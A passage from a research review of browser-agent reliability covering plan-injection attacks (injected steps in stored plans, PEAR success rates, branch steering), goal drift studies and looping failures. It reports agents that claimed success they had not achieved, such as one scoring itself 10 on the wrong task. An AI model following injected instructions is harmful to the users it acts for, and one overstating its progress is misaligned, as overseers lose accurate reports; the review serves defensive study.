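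*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to agents that plan before they act, recommends a verifier that inspects the plan before execution. The verifier should use a different prompt or model from the planner, so it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. However, a single inspection at the start can't catch a step added afterwards.

Another approach is to write the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent for graphical interfaces whose plan includes branches for every situation the planner expects. Text on the screen can't add an instruction to that plan, but it can still deceive the model that reads the screen, so that the agent takes a branch the attacker prefers. The paper calls this branch steering.

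Few browser agents fix their plans in advance. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports no known established web agent that strictly follows a full plan written in advance, so it introduces one built for the study. Fixing the plan early also wouldn't stop an attacker who can edit the file that stores it. Patlan and colleagues therefore call for memory systems that guarantee the integrity of stored context, and for models trained to notice when that context doesn't make sense.

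### From a web page to the plan

The experimenters wrote their injections directly into the stored context. Their results therefore measure what an agent does once its plan is corrupt, while the risk from an ordinary web page depends on two probabilities:

P(hijack through the plan) = P(injected step enters the plan) × P(agent completes it | step in the plan)

In the hardest WebVoyager attack on Agent-E, the agent had a 46 percent probability of completing the injected step once it was in the plan. The study does not estimate how often a web page could get such a step into the plan. If it happened in a hypothetical 5 percent of runs, the attack would succeed through the plan in 2.3 percent of runs (0.05 × 0.46).

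Patlan and colleagues call their attacker restricted because it can't change the user's request, the web pages, the standing instructions or the agent's code. They present the results as a lower bound on vulnerability. "Restricted" describes how much of the input the attacker can alter, but not how hard it is to get access. Anyone can post a review, but changing a stored plan requires a way into the user's device, a cloud service or a browser extension. The attacker must also act during the run, since Agent-E's plan lasts for only one session and the tailored injections drew on the agent's task and history.

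Such access is plausible. Patlan and colleagues cite a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which exposed stored chats and access keys. The incident shows that companies can leave agents' context unprotected, but not that anyone has altered a browser agent's plan.

An attacker without access to storage would have to insert the text through content the agent reads, which in Agent-E reaches the plan through the navigator's summaries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats this route as realistic: an outsider plants a false intermediate result in retrieved content, the agent revises its understanding of the task, and the effect lasts for the session. *Mind the Web* (2025) shows that comments, reviews and advertisements can carry injections framed as helpful guidance for the user's task. Page text can therefore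 have the close fit to the user's task that made plan injections effective, though an agent can follow such guidance without writing it into a plan.

The closest measurements come from tool-calling agents. In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of agents in which a planner assigns subtasks and an executor carries them out with software tools. They placed injections in the planner's initial input, its instructions to the executor, and the executor's report back. An injected sentence in a navigator's report would reach Agent-E's planner in much the same way as one in the executor's report. The table gives success rates for harmful actions over 840 combinations of user task and attack, each run three times.

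| Where the injection appears | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Instructions to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor's report to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner do the most damage, because an error there spreads to all the subtasks that follow. The GPT results support this more strongly than the researchers' grouping suggests. The researchers count an injection in the executor's report as an attack on the executor, although the planner reads that report. With GPT, this injection worked much better than one in the executor's instructions, but with Gemini it worked worse. The injections were again written directly into the messages, so even these rates assume that the injected text survives the executor's summary.

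Removing the planner's record of earlier steps would limit how long such text lasts, but the agent would complete far fewer tasks. Without an attack, a GPT-5 planner with a GPT-5-mini executor completed 87 percent of tasks when only the planner kept its history and 70 percent when neither did. Giving the executor its own history as well brought no measurable improvement for this pair. Agent-E starts each subtask in a fresh chat, which may therefore have little effect on how many tasks it completes, but discarding the planner's old reports would do more harm.

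Researchers could measure how often web pages corrupt plans by saving Agent-E's plan after every revision while it browses pages with injections. They could then count the runs in which a new step comes from the injected text, separately from runs in which the navigator follows that text within a single subtask but the plan never changes.

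## How agents lose the user's goal without an attacker

A browser agent can stop working on the user's task even when every page it reads is harmless and nobody has altered its plan. Suppose again that a user wants a kettle for less than 40 euros. The software may remove the price limit from the model's input when it trims the history. The agent may also overlook the limit while it is still in the input, so that it has no effect on the model's choice. Or the agent may restate the limit correctly but keep comparing expensive kettles, as it has for the past ten steps, because its recent behaviour outweighs the goal.

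Each failure needs a different fix. Better storage would restore a missing limit, and a reminder might be enough for an overlooked one. Rereading the goal may not help much if the agent can already state it.

Most agents receive the user's request at every step, so they rarely lose the request itself. More often, they lose information it refers to. In the WASP tests, for example, GPT-4o could no longer see which issue the user meant by "the given issue". It is harder to tell whether an agent overlooked a goal or let something else outweigh it, because in both cases the price limit is still in the input and the agent chooses the wrong kettle. The agent's written reasoning can help distinguish the two, but it isn't always reliable.

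### Unrelated tasks in a browser agent's history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents on live websites could resume an old task after doing other things in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (December 2025). From the 543 web tasks in WebCanvas, they kept 56 that an agent running on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 could still complete. A language model split each task in two, and the researchers checked that the second half left out something the agent could learn only from the first. In one pair, the agent opens IKEA's page of home essentials and filters it to items under 10 dollars. Later, the user asks it to add the first three items on that list to the favourites.

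Between the two halves of the original task, the researchers inserted records of unrelated web tasks until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. These records represent other errands that the user gave the agent in the meantime. They contain no attack, although the researchers call this "injecting" noise. Each recorded step contains a thought, an action, a reflection on the result and the web address. The researchers then placed the browser on the last page of the last unrelated task and gave the agent the second half of the original task.

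The history still contained the first half, including web addresses, so the agent had everything it needed. A run counted as a success only if the agent passed every checkpoint in the task. Tasks had 4.5 checkpoints on average, and fixed rules determined whether the agent had passed each one.

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini completed 46.2 percent of tasks with no unrelated history and 21.2 percent with 150,000 tokens of it. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without a separate reasoning phase, fell from 44.4 to 2.7 percent. The standard errors are at most 3.8 percentage points, far too small for chance to explain either fall. They imply about 170 runs per condition, or three per task.

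Adding unrelated history lengthened the context and also changed where the agent started. An agent with no unrelated history could carry on from where it had stopped, while the others started on the wrong website and had to navigate back. Chung and colleagues report that success dropped sharply as soon as they inserted any unrelated history, which suggests that having to navigate back caused much of the drop. To separate the two effects, they would have had to insert the same history but leave the browser on the right site.

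A retrieval counted as successful if the agent returned to the correct website. The table combines results from all lengths of inserted history, but the Llama 4 tests stopped at 75,000 tokens.

| Model | Never returned to the right site | Returned but failed | Returned and succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 48.0% | 26.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0% | 42.9% | 17.1% |
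| o4-mini | 40.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% |

In most runs where the agent never returned to the user's goal, it carried on with the latest unrelated task. When the user wanted the park map for Six Flags in Mexico and the latest record was a restaurant search on Yelp, the agent tended to keep looking for restaurants. It was acting on the history of a different task instead of the request the user had just made, which is more than a failure to recall an old detail.

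This measure doesn't distinguish between an agent that overlooked the user's goal and one that recalled it but gave something else more weight. An agent that remembered Six Flags but still clicked on another Yelp listing would count as a retrieval failure. Better evidence comes from runs in which the agent first summarized the relevant history. In a few of these runs, the summary described the right task, but the agent continued the unrelated one anyway.

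An agent can also return to the right website but lose the details of the task. One user wanted Carnival cruises from Miami to the Bahamas. The agent returned to Carnival's site, searched for cruises without specifying the route, and stopped. Among runs that reached the right site, Claude 3.7 completed 48 percent of tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 25 percent.

Chung and colleagues also sorted the runs by how they ended.

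| Model | Looped until the step limit | Hit the step limit without looping | Stopped too early | Technical and other errors | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.3% | 32.7% | 6.9% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.2% | 40.0% | 11.6% | 0.2% | 27.0% |
| o4-mini | 43.2% | 19.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 33.9% |

The success rates here are higher than in the retrieval table, so the two breakdowns seem to cover different sets of runs. The mix of errors showed no clear trend as the history grew. Loops were the most common failure for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The agent also lost the goal in many of the runs that hit the limit without looping, since it was searching the wrong part of a site, or the wrong site, without noticing.

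In a task about events in Boston, the user asked the agent to choose tickets on TicketCenter, but the agent stopped early. The researchers had left it on the music site SoundCloud, where it opened the page of a Selena Gomez song and reported success. When it evaluated its own work, it described the task as finding information about that song and gave itself a score of 10.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the test. Some of the splits are unnatural, such as opening a product page in one task and reading the price in another, and live websites change or block automated visitors. Lost goals also can't account for all the failures, because agents failed more than half the tasks even with no unrelated history, although an agent had completed every original task before the split.

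### A temporary goal that the agent doesn't drop

Goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long run, is easier to measure when every action clearly serves one goal or another. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, May 2025) studies drift in such a setting. Its agents manage a simulated stock portfolio through software tools rather than a browser, and each step is one trading quarter.

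In the experiments closest to a detour, the standing instructions gave the agent a lasting goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but told it to maximise profit first, until the fund held 5 billion dollars. Profitable stocks in the simulation had high emissions, so the agent couldn't pursue both goals at once. The researchers preset the fund to reach the threshold after 2 to 64 steps. The agent had to notice this by looking up the fund's value and then return to the emissions goal, and the researchers scored its next 10 steps.

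They calculated two drift scores, each relative to a baseline run in which the agent pursued the emissions goal from the start:

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in low-emission stocks, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in high-emission stocks. Drift scores range from 0 to 1, with negative results counted as 0. If the agent puts 80 percent of its money into low-emission stocks in the baseline run and 60 percent after a temporary profit goal, its drift through action is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures whether it also sells the stocks it bought earlier.

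All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku invested new money correctly, with action scores near zero, but it kept more of its old stocks as the temporary phase grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than the rest. Its action score was zero in all 240 runs, including those after 64 steps, and it drifted only slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions. Across models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action, so the agents were worse at undoing earlier decisions than at making new ones.

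For each model and length, all 20 test runs continued from the same recorded temporary phase. The runs therefore measure how often an agent recovers from one particular history, and a different history of the same length might give a different result. An agent that remembered both goals but forgot to look up the fund's value would also seem to drift.

Arike and colleagues then tested one possible reason why longer phases cause more drift, which is that the original instructions lie further back in the input. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. During the scored steps they added news and emails containing arguments for profit, so that the agent still faced a conflict. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than after a real temporary phase under the same pressure, so distance alone is a poor explanation.

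Another possibility is that the agent copies the pattern of its own earlier replies. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages of the temporary phase but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and it tended to be higher in the models that had drifted more in the original test. They consider this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies gibberish also fails to invest, which is scored as drift even though the agent isn't pursuing a rival goal.

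At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. The answers generally matched the agents' behaviour, and models that drifted more tended to misstate their goal more often. Without the news and emails, agents that misstated their goal nearly always described it as a mixture of profit and low emissions. GPT-4o was a partial exception to the general pattern. After 32 and 64 steps without the news and emails, it had drifted further than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both scores but misstated its goal less often. In some of these runs, GPT-4o may have remembered its goal but given it too little weight in its trades.

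### Newer models that take over a weaker model's history

If the pattern in the history matters, a strong model should do worse when it continues a weak model's work. Arike and colleagues found hints of this when they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue GPT-4o mini's runs, and Claude's action scores rose above zero for the first time. Menon, Saebo and colleagues made this the main test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), with newer models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

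They kept the trading simulation but changed the score, so that an agent could recover fully from earlier mistakes:

drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. With 80 percent of the budget in the right stocks and 20 percent in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. When the agent has invested everything, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks.

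Menon and colleagues first had the newer models work alone for 30 steps towards a profit goal while stakeholders sent messages complaining about the environment. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the profit goal in response to such messages, and had each newer model continue it for 10 steps while similar messages kept arriving. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it.

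In two further tests, GPT-4o mini had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. It continued for 10 steps after the switch was due, and a newer model took over for the next 10.

| History that the new model continued | Models that consistently returned to the assigned goal within 10 steps |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of drift under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
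| 16-step temporary goal, then 10 more steps | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking |
| 32-step temporary goal, then 10 more steps | GPT-5.1 |

"Returned" here means the score reached zero. The test lasted only ten steps, so a model that failed to return might have done so later.

Most of the models that failed after the 32-step phase still named the profit goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. When Qwen3-235B continued its own history after a temporary goal, it likewise noted that maximum profit was now its only objective. It identified two poor performers as good candidates for sale but kept both, citing the lack of an explicit order to sell.

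Qwen's excuse suggests that unclear instructions are another possible explanation. Menon and colleagues compared two versions of the standing instructions, one of which stated that the budget included money already invested. With the clearer version, GPT-5-mini went from struggling to follow its goal to following it consistently. The other models changed little. Some apparent drift is therefore a reasonable reading of vague instructions, but the main takeover tests used the clearer version, and most models still failed to recover fully.

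A model's own history can also mislead it. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. With thinking switched on, Claude usually noticed the new goal, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal.

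How well a model followed its original instructions did not predict how well it resisted drift. When a user's message directly contradicted those instructions, both GPT-5 models followed the instructions in every run and Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet Qwen was among the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, but recovered better than Qwen in some of the other tests. Training a model to rank its instructions correctly may therefore do little for an agent whose own past actions have strayed from the goal.

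Agents recovered much more easily in a second simulation, where they ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Their assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the runs also differed in length, and the models may have been biased toward some goals over others. The rankings of individual models are uncertain in both simulations because each test had only 5 runs here and 10 in the trading simulation.

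### Tracing a failed run to a forgotten constraint or a missing step

A falling success rate is weak evidence that an agent has lost its goal, because small errors accumulate over a long task even if the agent never forgets anything. Finding out what went wrong requires reading the failed runs.

Wang, Bai and colleagues introduce HORIZON, a benchmark for systematically testing agents on long tasks, in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026). They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. For the web tests, they took tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed every time in a baseline run and combined them into longer ones. Success on the web collapsed when they combined only a few tasks.

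A language model then read the failed runs and sorted the causes of failure into seven categories, which can overlap. Four categories relate to lost goals, and the web examples show how an annotator would distinguish them.

| Category in HORIZON | Web example | State of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new products, then puts a refurbished one in the basket after long navigation | The "new only" condition is still in the input, but the agent doesn't apply it |
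| Memory limitation | The agent scrolls through a list of contributors and loses the earlier counts of their contributions | The software has dropped the counts from the input |
| Planning error | The agent looks for the answer with the most votes without sorting by votes, and cites one with few | The goal is present, but the agent has skipped a step it depends on |
| History error accumulation | A click fails, and the agent repeats it for several steps | The goal may be intact while an early mistake spreads |

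To classify the refurbished product error, an annotator has to check whether the model's input still contained the condition when the agent chose the product. If it did, the agent forgot a constraint. If the software had already cut the condition, the memory design was at fault, and a better model would have failed too. The search for the most popular answer failed because the agent left out the subgoal of sorting the answers, even though it remembered what the user wanted. A longer history or a reminder of the request would not necessarily have helped.

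The boundaries between HORIZON's categories are less clear in its detailed definitions, which also count constraints that have scrolled out of the input as "catastrophic forgetting". The examples would place these under memory limitation. The category also doesn't separate constraints the agent overlooked from those it remembered but gave too little weight. The agent with the refurbished product may never have looked back at the condition, or may have recalled it and still continued with what it was doing.

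Wang and colleagues checked the labels on 40 failed runs using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 between two human experts and 0.84 between the language model and one human annotator. The higher figure may mean that the model learned to apply the categories as that person did, since the experts often disagreed about the right label. The 40 runs also covered four domains, so few of them were web cases.

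They conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant in long tasks, but their totals support this better for planning than for memory. Forgotten constraints, memory limits and false assumptions together made up 27.5 percent of the failures across all four domains, while the other four categories, including planning errors, made up 72.5 percent.

### Lost goals in a hijacked agent

In a detour, as in the test by Chung and colleagues, the agent begins a task, spends time on something unrelated, and has to find its way back from the wrong page. Their results offer one explanation for why, in some runs on the long GitLab tasks, the agent didn't complete the user's goal even though a defence had stopped the attacker's. However, the interruptions differ greatly in size. The shortest history in Chung's test with unrelated tasks was 25,000 tokens, whereas hijacked runs under WebTrap took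 only about seven more steps than unaffected ones.

The drift experiments suggest how a hijack could continue after the injected text has left the model's input. The agent's own steps towards the injected goal remain in the history, and a model that continues the pattern of recent steps would keep pursuing that goal. Early in a hijack, though, this tendency should favour the user's task, because nearly all the earlier steps served it, and would shift towards the injected goal only as hijacked steps accumulate. GPT-4o mini's misleading histories were 26 to 42 steps long, longer than an entire WebTrap run of about 20, so they can't show whether a handful of hijacked steps is enough. WebTrap's own test of action inertia can't show this either, because it used prepared histories without an injection.

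Drift through inaction might also occur on the web. An agent that realises it has followed a stranger's instruction might return to the user's task without reversing a password or permission change, just as the trading agents bought the right stocks without selling the wrong ones. Anyone who watched only the agent's next actions would think it had recovered.

None of these experiments included an attacker, and their competing goals had an authority that an injected goal lacks. The trading agents had instructions to pursue the temporary goal, and the unrelated web tasks looked like earlier requests from the same user. A model might drop an injected instruction sooner. An agent that loses the user's goal also doesn't necessarily keep pursuing the attacker's. One that repeats whatever it did last would prolong a hijack, but one that overlooks old instructions could also overlook the injected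 one, and the hijack would lapse.

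## Why browser agents repeat actions and stall

An agent can loop or stall while still pursuing the user's goal, and either failure can also end a hijack. A loop is an action or cycle of actions that the agent repeats without making progress. A stall is any stretch of steps without verified progress, whether or not the actions repeat.

### Loops, and stalling without them

The table applies the main patterns to the earlier example, in which a user wants a kettle for less than 40 euros.

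| Pattern | Example | Does the page change? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The agent presses "Apply" again and again on the same page | No |
| Click without effect | The agent clicks a dead button and carries on as if it had worked | No |
| Scrolling back and forth | The agent scrolls down the list of kettles, back up, and down again | Yes, but the same views return |
| Navigation cycle | The agent opens a product, goes back to the results and opens the same product | Yes, but the same pages return |
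| Repeated search | The agent rewords its search several times and gets much the same results | Slightly |
| Stalling without repetition | The agent opens one unhelpful page after another | Yes |

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) defines most of these patterns in much the same way. Its definition of a click without effect requires only one click that the agent fails to correct, so this pattern isn't always a loop.

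Stalling without repetition is the hardest pattern to spot, because every step looks new. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models exploring a website tend to follow obvious links, such as those to product pages, and overlook sections on sales or rewards programmes. An agent with this habit could open a different page at every step and never reach the one it needs.

### How a failed click becomes a loop

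Suppose that at step 6 the agent has typed the price limit and clicks "Apply", but an invisible layer of the page covers the button. The browser software sends the click to the right spot and reports no error, but nothing happens, so the page looks the same at step 7 as it did at step 6. The agent doesn't compare the two. It may treat the page as still loading, or it may choose its next action based only on the task, which still requires applying the price limit.

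In the notation used earlier, the two inputs are

x₆ = (gᵤ, h₅, o₆)

x₇ = (gᵤ, h₅ + (o₆, r₆, a₆), o₇), where o₇ = o₆

At step 7, the user's goal and the page are the same as at step 6, and the history has one more click in it. If the model gave that click a high probability at step 6, little in the new input would lower it. The agent clicks again, and the input at step 8 is nearly the same.

An agent that sees only the current page is worse off, because x₇ is identical to x₆. Only randomness in the model's choice of action can end the loop. If the agent has a 90 percent chance of repeating the click at each step, the probability that it repeats the click ten more times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

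An agent can tell from its history that a click failed, but only if it compares the page before and after the click. Otherwise, each failed attempt adds another copy of the same action to the history, which the model may then imitate. Arike and colleagues found hints of such copying in their trading agents.

Scrolling back and forth is different because each scroll succeeds. The agent scrolls down to look for a filter, doesn't find it, and scrolls up to recheck the top of the page. It can detect the loop only if it recognises a view it has already searched. Longer loops are harder to recognise. If the software keeps only three past observations, an agent that returns to a page after visiting five others can no longer see its first visit and has to rely on what it wrote at the time.

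### The failed runs of GPT-5.5

Gan and colleagues' audit, published in October 2026, covers GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena. The tasks take place on self-hosted copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, GitLab and a map service. The agent reads a simplified version of each page's code and picks page elements by number. OpenAI has since followed GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models.

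An automatic evaluator scored each run. Reviewers then examined the runs it had marked as failures, using the website's state, screenshots and the action record, and changed the verdict where the agent had completed the task. They did not recheck the runs the evaluator had passed, so any it wrongly passed still count as successes in the totals.

The reviewers labelled the failures from the most successful of four set-ups. That set-up gave the agent up to 25 steps, memory notes and "guide text", which is written advice on how to carry out similar tasks. The agent completed 63 tasks and failed 102. The reviewers gave each failed run one label, for the first error that materially reduced its chance of success.

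| First serious error | Failed runs, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Scrolling back and forth | 32 |
| Exploration unfinished when the steps ran out | 13 |
| Answer given too early | 13 |
| Invalid action | 9 |
| Form or edit left incomplete | 8 |
| Exact repetition | 7 |
| Wrong value or item | 6 |
| Click without effect | 4 |
| Repeated search | 3 |
| Unsupported guess | 3 |
| Navigation loop | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

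The five patterns of repetition and ineffective clicking add up to 48 runs, or 47 percent of the failures. Excluding the ineffective clicks, which may not have been repeated, leaves 44 runs, or 43 percent. In some of the 13 runs with unfinished exploration, the agent may have stalled without repeating actions.

These counts probably understate how often the agent looped. If it opened the wrong project and then scrolled up and down for 15 steps, the run would count as a wrong-item error, because that error came first. It's also hard to tell from the labels why the agent started to loop. An agent may scroll back and forth because it doesn't know where to look next, and it still wouldn't know if something stopped it from scrolling.

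### Measuring progress at each step

To see how far a failed run got, Gan and colleagues divide each task into subgoals that a reviewer can check. With m subgoals, let zₖ(t) be 1 if the evidence shows that subgoal k is complete after step t, and 0 if not. Progress and its change are

P(t) = [z₁(t) + z₂(t) + ... + zₘ(t)] / m

Δ(t) = P(t) − P(t−1)

Suppose the kettle task has four subgoals: open the kettle listings, apply the price limit, put a suitable kettle in the basket, and reach checkout.

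| Step | Action | Subgoals complete | P(t) | Δ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the kettle listings | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Applies the price limit | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Scrolls down | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Scrolls up | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | Clears the price limit by mistake | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The agent stalls at steps 3 and 4, and its progress falls at step 5. Its highest progress remains 0.50, which Gan and colleagues record separately so that a later mistake doesn't hide what the agent had achieved.

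In the 40 analysable failed runs where GPT-5.5 used up all its steps, the highest verified progress averaged 56.2 percent, so the agent typically got stuck with more than half the task done. Eight runs reached at least 80 percent, and none reached 100.

The agent's own estimates suggest that most progress comes early. They rose by an average of 23.6 percentage points after the first action and 19.0 after the second, but by only 4.2 after the sixth. The agent tends to overestimate its progress, however, and in seven of the 102 failed runs it claimed to have completed everything. Gan and colleagues recommend checking whether the task is complete or trying another approach when progress levels off after a fast start.

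An agent can also stall after it has found the answer. On a task about the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport, GPT-5.5 had the answer, about 3 hours and 24 minutes, by step 4. It then tried to finish with actions in a format the software couldn't execute.

### When more steps help

A larger step budget gives an agent more chances to recover, but also more time to loop or undo correct work. With memory notes but no guide text, GPT-5.5 completed 58 of the 165 tasks with a 15-step budget and 57 with a 25-step budget. With both memory notes and guide text, it completed 61 tasks with 15 steps and 63 with 25.

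For the agent with notes only, most of the drop in the automatic score under the longer budget came from successes the evaluator missed. The score fell from 49 at 15 steps to 43 at 25, but reviewers found 9 missed successes at 15 steps and 14 at 25.

Gan and colleagues ran each task once per set-up and warn against comparing the two budgets directly. With so few runs, a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance, and a modest benefit could go undetected. The results give no sign that ten extra steps helped much, but they don't show that they did harm.

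Other agents have done better with higher step limits. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Microsoft model that works from screenshots, with limits from 15 to 100 steps. Its success rate rose with the limit on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks that use live websites, as did the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built on the same base but trained differently.

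The results are compatible if the two budgets cut off different kinds of run:

extra successes = runs still making progress at the old limit × share of them that finish within the new one

Fara-7B took an average of 16.5 actions on WebVoyager tasks, and the number varied widely, so a limit of 15 must have ended many runs that were still making progress. If most of GPT-5.5's unfinished runs were already looping at step 15, it would have spent ten more steps mostly scrolling. Gan and colleagues don't break down the 15-step failures by cause, so this explanation is untested.

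### Two other counts of stuck agents

In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for loops in a much smaller agent, BrowserForge-4B. They trained it from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on browsing records from a wide range of websites. It sees only screenshots and clicks on coordinates. They sampled 100 of its runs on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live sites, and gave each run one label according to a fixed order of priority.

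| Outcome | Rule | Runs, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Click loop | Four or more clicks on the same point with no change | 29 |
| Back loop | Three or more uses of the back button | 22 |
| Scrolling at the end | Run ends with five or more scrolls in a row | 20 |
| Completed | Agent finishes or gives an answer | 11 |
| Access blocked | Agent mentions a block or a test for robots | 9 |
| Step limit | Agent uses all 30 steps without any of these patterns | 8 |
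| No action | Run is empty | 1 |

The agent repeated actions in 71 of the 100 runs, and only 8 runs ran out of steps without repetition. Allowing more steps would therefore help this agent little unless it could break out of its loops. Tang and colleagues attribute the click loops to perception: the agent misses its target, doesn't notice that nothing happened, and clicks the same point again.

The 11 completed runs don't fit the agent's reported success rate of 33.3 percent on the whole benchmark. A random sample of 100 runs would almost never contain so few successes. The count may be low because the rules put some successful runs in a loop category. For example, an agent that went back three times while comparing products could have completed the task and still met the rule for a back loop.

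In a Google DeepMind study, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) also found that repetition was the most common failure. They used WebArena-Lite, as Gan and colleagues did, but had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the failures. A run counted as "stuck midway" if it failed and either its last few actions were identical or it repeated a short sequence of actions and pages. In a check of ten such runs, the model's labels all matched the human labels. Stuck runs made up about 42 to 49 percent for the three agents they first compared, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Google's Gemma.

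It is tempting to rank the agents by these figures, but they count different things.

| Study | Agent | Share with repetition | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 47% | Failed runs |
| Tang and colleagues | BrowserForge-4B | 71% | All sampled runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | All runs |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in loops in a larger share of its runs than GPT-5.5, though their rates look similar when calculated on different bases. GPT-5.5 got stuck in 48 of its 165 runs, or 29 percent. Gemini failed about 75 percent of its runs and got stuck in about 64 percent of those failures, which is about 48 percent of all its runs.

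Even the DeepMind study may not use the same denominator throughout. It gives the rate of stuck runs for a fine-tuned Gemma as 42 percent or more in one place and about 33 percent in another. The two figures could be consistent if the higher one is a share of failed runs only. The agent completed 30.9 percent of its tasks, so 33 percent of all its runs would be about 48 percent of its failed runs.

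The labels still differ after the figures are converted to the same base. If an agent opens the wrong page and then repeats itself until the run ends, the run would count as stuck in the DeepMind study, but Gan and colleagues would label the earlier mistake. Tang and colleagues' rules could apply even to a run that was going well.

The agents' controls also affect which loops appear. An agent that clicks on coordinates can miss a button by a few pixels and hit an empty part of the page. GPT-5.5 chose from numbered elements, so it was less likely to make this error, though it could still choose an element that didn't exist. This may partly explain why dead clicks are the most common loop in BrowserForge-4B and scrolling is the most common in GPT-5.5, though the models also differ in other ways.

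### Checks for change and loop flags

The most direct remedy is for the software to compare the page before and after each action. If nothing has changed, it can report to the agent that the click failed, which interrupts the sequence of events that caused the loop at "Apply".

This check misses loops in which the page changes. In the audit, only 11 of the 48 runs left the page unchanged, 7 with exact repetition and 4 with ineffective clicks. The other 37 involved scrolling, searching or moving between pages. GPT-5.5's memory mechanism already checked the result of each action, but scrolling back and forth was still its most common failure.

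The system that Awadallah and colleagues used to produce Fara-7B's training data has one model that directs the work and another that operates the browser. After every action, the directing model receives the two latest screenshots and the full list of actions, then sets two flags. The first records whether the action explains the difference between the screenshots, and the second records whether the browsing model has repeatedly failed at the same thing. The system tries again if the first flag indicates a failure and makes a new plan if the second indicates a loop.

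A scroll always passes the first test because it explains why the view moved. The loop flag is meant to catch the wider pattern of repetition. The same system also removes some pointless actions from the browsing model's options. For example, the model can't choose to scroll up when the page is already at the top.

Loops appeared more often in longer tasks. Awadallah and colleagues discarded up to 25 percent of the completed runs on shopping lists of three to seven items because the loop flag had stayed on for more than three steps in a row. For single-item purchases, they reported a looping rate of 7.5 percent. Successful runs averaged about 51 actions for the lists and 10 for single items. If the chance of a loop were the same at every step, a rate of 7.5 percent over 10 steps would grow to about 32 percent over 51. Agents may therefore loop more often in longer tasks just because those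 tasks have more steps, although the two percentages may not use exactly the same criterion.

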